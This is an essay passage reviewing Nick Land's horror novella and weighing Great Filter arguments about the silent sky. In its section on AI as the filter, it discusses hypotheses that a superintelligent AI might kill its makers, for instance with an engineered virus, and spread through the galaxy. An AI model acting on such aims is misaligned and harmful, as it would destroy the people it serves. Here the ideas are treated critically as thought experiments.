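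Land followed this rule more strictly a year later in *Chasm*. As Le recounts, a ship's crew carries a sealed black cargo to the deepest part of the ocean, loses sleep, and begins to go mad and die. The survivors sink the cargo unopened. The Electric Philosopher, who thought the earlier novella brilliant, found this one tighter and much harder to explain, which was an improvement by Land's standards.

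### Whether it frightens anyone

Reviewers disagreed about whether the novella is frightening. The review blog Coagulopath found it dense and scary, with an excellent ending whose implications took a few moments to sink in. The Electric Philosopher called it pure Lovecraft, sometimes too cryptic but better on a second reading, and enjoyed the affectionate cameo by the blogger Scott Alexander, which Land included without asking him. The reader ceoln gave it two stars in *Ineffective horror*, objecting that three people go into a fairly interesting game and come out again while Land uses a lot of long words to insist that this is terrifying.

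The complaint applies to Land's theory as well as his prose. ceoln argues that horror needs something concrete and visceral, and that the bare idea of something unimagined wiping out humanity someday is not horrible. The favourable reviews partly support this, because the reviewers were responding to things they could picture. Coagulopath praises the apocalyptic scale of the game and calls the philosophy around it "fluff", and The Electric Philosopher singles out an ancient city around a ruined machine.

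ceoln also objects that Land drops his most promising material, the creepy toy and the classmate's suicide attempt. But the suicide attempt may be the one place where abstract horror works. It is concrete, it happens to a child, and Land never makes clear what in Suzy's ideas could have had such an effect. He might have done better to stay at the school.

ceoln had come to the novella through a book that is partly a commentary on it and preferred the commentary. That book is Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, by the critic Elizabeth Sandifer, who treats Land, Curtis Yarvin and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as her three main characters. In its published form it collects seven essays on the alt-right and the end of the world, which Eruditorum Press advertised as a mixture of "menacing horror philosophy and snarky humor". Sandifer takes Land seriously as a philosophical pessimist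 while allowing that nobody is quite sure whether he is serious. In an excerpt posted by Eruditorum Press in 2016, she describes his horror fiction as largely about invasion and contact with the outside.

Sandifer's most specific claim about the novella is political. In Eruditorum Press' *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*, she connects it with *The Dark Enlightenment*, Land's long essay on neoreaction, where she thinks he turns poor white racists into forces of abstract horror. She finds the same idea in the novella, which she thinks repeatedly suggests that the soundest way to survive most versions of the end of the world is tribal loyalty and hostility to outsiders. She concedes that Land may be right about this, but objects that of all the ways to refuse the modern world, he has rushed to the most dramatic and therefore one of the least interesting.

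The game's later levels, in which small remnants fight over very little, fit her reading, and even the admiring Electric Philosopher noticed the gloom of the Dark Enlightenment in them. But all the players eventually die, however loyal they were to their tribes. Hostility to outsiders may get a group through one more level, but it would also make it harder for the groups to cooperate on the shortages that are killing them all.

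## Does the silence point to a coming catastrophe, and could AI be its cause?

In the novella, Jack infers the end of civilization from an empty sky. Land makes the same inference in his Xenosystems post and thinks astronomers keep strengthening it: "With every new exo-planet discovery, the Great Filter becomes darker." Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, also thought the discovery of the planet Kepler-186f slightly raised the probability that humans will soon be extinct, as he wrote in Discover's *Why Habitable Exoplanets Are Bad News for Humanity's Future*. Kepler-186f was the first planet of almost exactly Earth's size found in a habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where water could be liquid.

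"Slightly" is the right word, because finding a planet affects the filter argument only if it changes our estimate of how many suitable planets exist. Astronomers had confirmed about a thousand planets around other stars when Land's post appeared in December 2013, and NASA's count passed 6,000 in September 2025. But in November 2013, Erik Petigura, Andrew Howard and Geoffrey Marcy had already estimated from the Kepler telescope's data that about 22 percent of Sun-like stars have a roughly Earth-sized planet in the habitable zone. Even if every Sun-like star had one, the total would be less than five times that estimate.

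Even a tenfold rise in the number of planets would make little difference to our chances. The filter would have to be ten times as strong, but the extra strength could lie behind us or ahead. Suppose the steps before our stage cut the number of candidates by 0 to 20 powers of ten, and the steps after it by 0 to 10, with all 231 combinations of whole numbers equally likely. Before we look at the sky, there is a 9.1 percent chance that the second number is zero, so that nothing ahead stops us. A silent galaxy with 10 billion suitable planets rules out every combination that adds up to less than ten, which lowers our chance to 6.3 percent. With 100 billion planets, it drops to 6.1 percent. On these made-up but fairly neutral assumptions, Land is right that more planets are bad news, but nearly all of the drop comes from the silence we already knew about.

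When Gizmodo asked Hanson about Kepler's results, he placed the filter no more precisely than somewhere between dead planets and civilizations that change their galaxy. Finding habitable planets rules out only the first step on his list, a suitable star system, as the filter. Most of the remaining steps are biological, and our ancestors got through those. Snyder-Beattie thought the really bad news would be finding Kepler-186f full of intelligent life.

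### What a second origin of life would add

An independent origin of life would be much more informative, for the reasons Bostrom gave when he hoped that Mars was lifeless. Neither of the two well-known candidates is good enough yet.

NASA's Perseverance rover found the first in 2024, in a speckled mudstone in Jezero Crater on Mars. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the specks appear to contain vivianite and greigite, iron minerals that microbes on Earth can produce when they feed on organic matter. These minerals can also form without life. Finding out whether microbes made them will probably require studying the sample in laboratories on Earth, but it is still on Mars.

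The second is K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away. In April 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan's team at Cambridge reported signs in its atmosphere of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mostly from marine plankton. Other teams reanalysed the data and found no convincing evidence of the gas. Researchers had also detected it in a comet, so its presence alone would be weak evidence of life. We would nonetheless learn more from a confirmed detection of life on K2-18b than from Martian microbes, because life that far away is unlikely to share an origin with ours.

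A larger survey might help to locate the filter. In their review *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) worked out what telescopes would see if the filter were late. Signs of life should be abundant, and signs of technology should be rare or missing, especially if civilizations fail soon after reaching our stage. But we would see the same pattern in a galaxy full of bacteria where complex cells hardly ever evolve, and they note that the rarity of complex cells is the most common suggestion for an early filter. So we would also need to know what kind of life the telescopes had found.

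### Grace's argument for a late filter

Land's best support comes from an argument he doesn't use. Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, made it in her 2010 thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*. The argument relies on the self-indication assumption, under which the fact that we exist counts in favor of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in our situation that it implies.

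Suppose that one civilization in the galaxy reaches our stage if the filter is early, and that a thousand reach it and all of them fail if the filter is late. We would see an empty sky in both cases. If we start by thinking the two cases equally likely, the rule multiplies the odds of a late filter by a thousand, because that case contains a thousand times as many civilizations like ours. The probability of a late filter then rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. Someone who began 99 percent sure that the filter was early would end up 91 percent sure that it was late.

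No telescope observation will change the odds that much. But the rule conflicts with Bostrom's claim that we cannot infer from our own existence whether intelligent life is common. Bostrom rejects the rule, and his best-known objection is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since under the rule the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd, but defenders of the rule accept it, partly because the rival rules also have strange consequences.

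So Grace's argument is a serious reason to worry, but only for people who accept the rule. It also leaves open what the filter does, because the calculation would be the same if all thousand civilizations stayed at home and lived well for a billion years.

### Why the sky may be empty anyway

The filter argument depends largely on our surprise at the silence. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that we should never have been surprised. People usually multiply together a single best guess for each step and get a large number of civilizations, but this ignores their uncertainty about each guess.

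The paper gives a simple example in which a galaxy has 100 billion stars and a civilization needs nine things to go right, each with a one in ten chance. The expected number of civilizations is a hundred, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If we don't know the nine chances, and each could be anything from zero to one in five, the average is still a hundred civilizations. But the galaxy is empty more than a fifth of the time, because sometimes several of the chances are very small.

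We know so little about the origin of life in the real universe that plausible estimates of how often it arises differ by many powers of ten. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges from the scientific literature and accounted for the silence, they estimated a 53 to 99.6 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 39 to 85 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

This weakens Land's case a good deal. In the earlier example with 231 combinations, let the early steps cost anything up to 200 powers of ten instead of 20. The silence of 10 billion planets then lowers our chance of a clear road only from 9.1 to 8.9 percent, since almost all the combinations had an early filter strong enough to explain it. We learn most about the thing we were most ignorant of, which is how life begins. (Someone who accepts Grace's rule will disagree, because the rule gives very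 little weight to the possibilities in which hardly anyone exists.)

Hanson himself changed the picture in 2021, when he, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They start from a different puzzle, which is why we seem to have arrived so early. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, and if a species like ours has to get through several hard steps, most such species should appear long after today. They propose that expanding civilizations, which Hanson calls "grabby", will fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers, so we had to appear early or not at all.

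"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they expand so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do. On this account, the sky near us is silent because we couldn't have evolved here if a grabby civilization had already arrived. This is another observation selection effect, and it requires no catastrophe. More gloomily, if grabby civilizations grow out of quiet ones like ours, the chance of making that transition must be about one in ten thousand or less for us to expect even one other quiet civilization in the whole history of our galaxy.

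The hard steps are also in dispute. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright argue that the steps may not have been improbable. A step can look unique because the first lineage to take it occupied the niche and shut out others, or because other lineages that took it died out without leaving a trace. Long delays may have occurred because conditions on Earth weren't yet suitable, as when animals couldn't evolve until there was enough oxygen. On this view, humans evolved about when Earth's environment allowed it.

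This hypothesis is probably the recent idea most favorable to Land, because if the steps behind us were easy, more of the filter lies ahead. But biologists still have to test it, and it moves some of the difficulty from evolution to geology, since a planet that stays habitable for four billion years and slowly fills with oxygen may be rare. Other researchers still look for the bottleneck in biology. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), for example, concerns the genetic code and symbolic language.

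If the hard steps are real, though, Land is wrong to picture the filter as something that hunts its victims. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra consider a version of Hanson's model in which each biological step would typically take 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. In that case, they write, "The Great Filter would be time." Most planets would run out of time before life on them got through the steps.

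### Could AI be the filter?

The filter may still be late. Bostrom suspected that a late filter would be a technology that nearly every civilization discovers, and AI is the obvious candidate. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett makes the case for AI in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), where he describes a race between AI and space travel. AI develops quickly because software can help to improve itself, while space travel develops slowly because it has to deal with energy, materials and fragile bodies. So a civilization is likely to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond its makers' abilities, while it still lives on one planet and a single disaster could destroy it.

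Garrett describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival powers may give it control of weapons, and a conflict could escalate into nuclear war faster than anyone intended. Once superintelligent, AI might see its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus.

He then estimates how many civilizations we should expect to detect. The Drake equation multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form by the chances of life, intelligence and technology, and then by L, the number of years for which a civilization transmits. With optimistic values for the biology, the number transmitting at any one time is about 0.01 × L. If AI ends them after 100 to 200 years, only one or two are transmitting in the galaxy at once, and our telescopes would very likely miss them.

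This explains why we hear no radio signals, but the Great Filter argument is about expansion, so we have to count every civilization that has ever existed. Garrett's figures imply one new civilization every hundred years, or 100 million over ten billion years. If AI destroyed all but one in ten thousand of them, 10,000 would be left, and any one of those could have filled the galaxy long ago. Alexander, the blogger who has a cameo in the novella, makes this general point against most of the usual candidates for the filter in *Don’t fear the Filter* (2014). He allows that unfriendly AI might fit in theory but finds it hard to believe that it happens to nearly everyone.

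A worse problem is that an AI that kills its makers would survive them, with their factories and a use for more energy. It could travel between the stars more easily than they could, so we should see it. The objection is familiar, and one online post is titled *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, where UFAI stands for unfriendly AI. Garrett partly concedes it when he writes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space. He takes the absence of such civilizations as further evidence that something stops everyone within a few centuries, but his virus would leave the machines running. Only his nuclear war would destroy both the machines and their makers, and in that case AI is one more way to start a war. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same difficulty. One of the website's readers added that superintelligent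 machines would reach a space colony before we did, which weakens Garrett's hope that settling other planets would protect us.

Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in *Scientific American* in 2024 that the machines might stay at home. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes the passage and disputes it. Rees and Livio argue that natural selection made us aggressive, but machines that design their own successors don't go through it and need not want to expand. That may be true of many machines, but to explain the silence it has to be true of practically all of them. As soon as one machine makes copies that differ in how much they spread, something very like natural selection starts again.

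In a related 2026 proposal, Sergey Popov suggests that much of the appeal of colonizing the galaxy is prestige and romance, which a rational AI would ignore. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that a rational AI would still want backups in case of disaster, and that sending them would take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe moving at one percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a square kilometre of solar panels in space could collect in less than a day at perfect efficiency. At that speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. So he thinks the filter must come before a civilization has self-sustaining machine industry in space. He also notes that companies are already trying to build the first pieces of such an industry. In March 2026, SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a chip factory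 and said that about 80 percent of its output would go into orbit. If they succeed, space technology may not lag as far behind AI as Garrett expects.

But Ivliev also expects the probes to be small, quiet and hard to notice, which weakens his conclusion. Nobody has searched the solar system for dormant ten-kilogram objects. If advanced machines expand that quietly, the galaxy could already contain them, and the objection that we would see a rogue AI is much weaker. The objection still applies to an AI that takes all the energy it can get, which is the kind people who worry about AI usually have in mind.

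An AI could also be invisible because it moves too fast. The post *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* accepts the visibility objection and tries to answer it with an AI that travels faster than light, which is impossible as far as physicists know. A slower AI could in principle have a similar effect. If it set out from a million light years away at 99 percent of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 10,000 years after we could first see it. Hanson's grabby aliens are hard to see for the same reason, and some of them might well be machines that eliminated their makers. Their speed could hide such machines in other galaxies, but any in our own have had billions of years to reach us, so they must be very rare or very quiet.

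AI is therefore a poor explanation of the silence, but that doesn't mean AI is safe. The late part of the filter is the chance that a civilization like ours gives rise to something visible across space. An AI that replaced us would count, so our planet could pass the filter without us. Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI the largest part of it. He didn't base that estimate on the silence, and one in six is far too low for a Great Filter, which has to stop nearly every civilization. If we are alone in the galaxy, no one else has ever built an AI here, so we can't learn from the silence what happens when somebody does.

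### What Land wrote about AI

Le thinks Land had already named AI as the filter. In his reading, AI is what Land calls the exterminator, and the filter will reach us through the technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence. This reading would fit Land's writing from the 1990s, in which he welcomes machines replacing us, but it would be open to the visibility objection.

The sentence Le quotes in support of this reading is evidence against it. Land writes that any true AI, "friendly or unfriendly", would begin its conscious life in "soul-scouring cosmic horror", because its mind would come up against the Great Filter. An AI could hardly encounter the filter with horror if it were the filter. Land's wording also covers friendly AI, so the horror does not depend on whether the AI means us harm. The phrases Moynihan quotes from "Exterminator" fit Land's sentence better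 than they fit Le's reading, because in them the hunter is the Great Filter itself. When Land lists where the threat might lie in the Xenosystems post, he mentions "the hidden laws of technological evolution" but never singles out AI. We have only fragments of the essay, but they support reading AI as something that encounters the filter and is perhaps its next victim.

Read this way, Land's sentence is a clever use of the visibility objection. A newly conscious AI looks at the sky and sees no machines. If many civilizations have reached the point of building something like it, then none of those machines spread across the galaxy either, and it has the same reason to be afraid as we do. But the AI might instead work out that life rarely begins, conclude that it was the first of its kind, and feel no horror.

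Land returned to the subject in 2015 in a lecture course on the risk from AI. Book Summaries' *Anthropol*, a set of notes on its eight sessions, describes an imaginary security agency meant to protect humanity from intelligent machines. So Le is right that Land sees AI as a threat to us. In the last session, however, Land treats the filter as something outside the AI. He argues that a superintelligence spread over large distances would split into competing copies, because signals between its parts take time, and that only a common external threat, such as a Great Filter, could hold it together. This is also a good answer to Rees and Livio, since competing copies would bring natural selection back.

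The first session takes up the dark forest, an idea from the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin. Two intelligent species can't know each other's intentions, and either might suddenly leap ahead in technology, so each has to treat the other as a threat. In Liu's novel, the survivors hide and shoot at anyone who reveals their position. These survivors are closer than AI is to the hunter in "Exterminator", although there would be many of them and their motives would be easy to understand. According to CERN Courier's review *The Great Silence* (2018), Milan Ćirković, who wrote a book on the Fermi paradox, is fond of a mechanical version in which swarms of deadly probes attack any civilization they notice. The reviewer points out that the two ideas fit together well, because the probes would give everyone a reason to hide.

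The survival of life on Earth is some evidence against hunters who kill all life they detect. Oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and a good telescope around another star could have detected it at almost any time since. Hunters who wait for radio signals are harder to rule out, because we have been sending them for little more than a century and they have not yet reached most of the galaxy.
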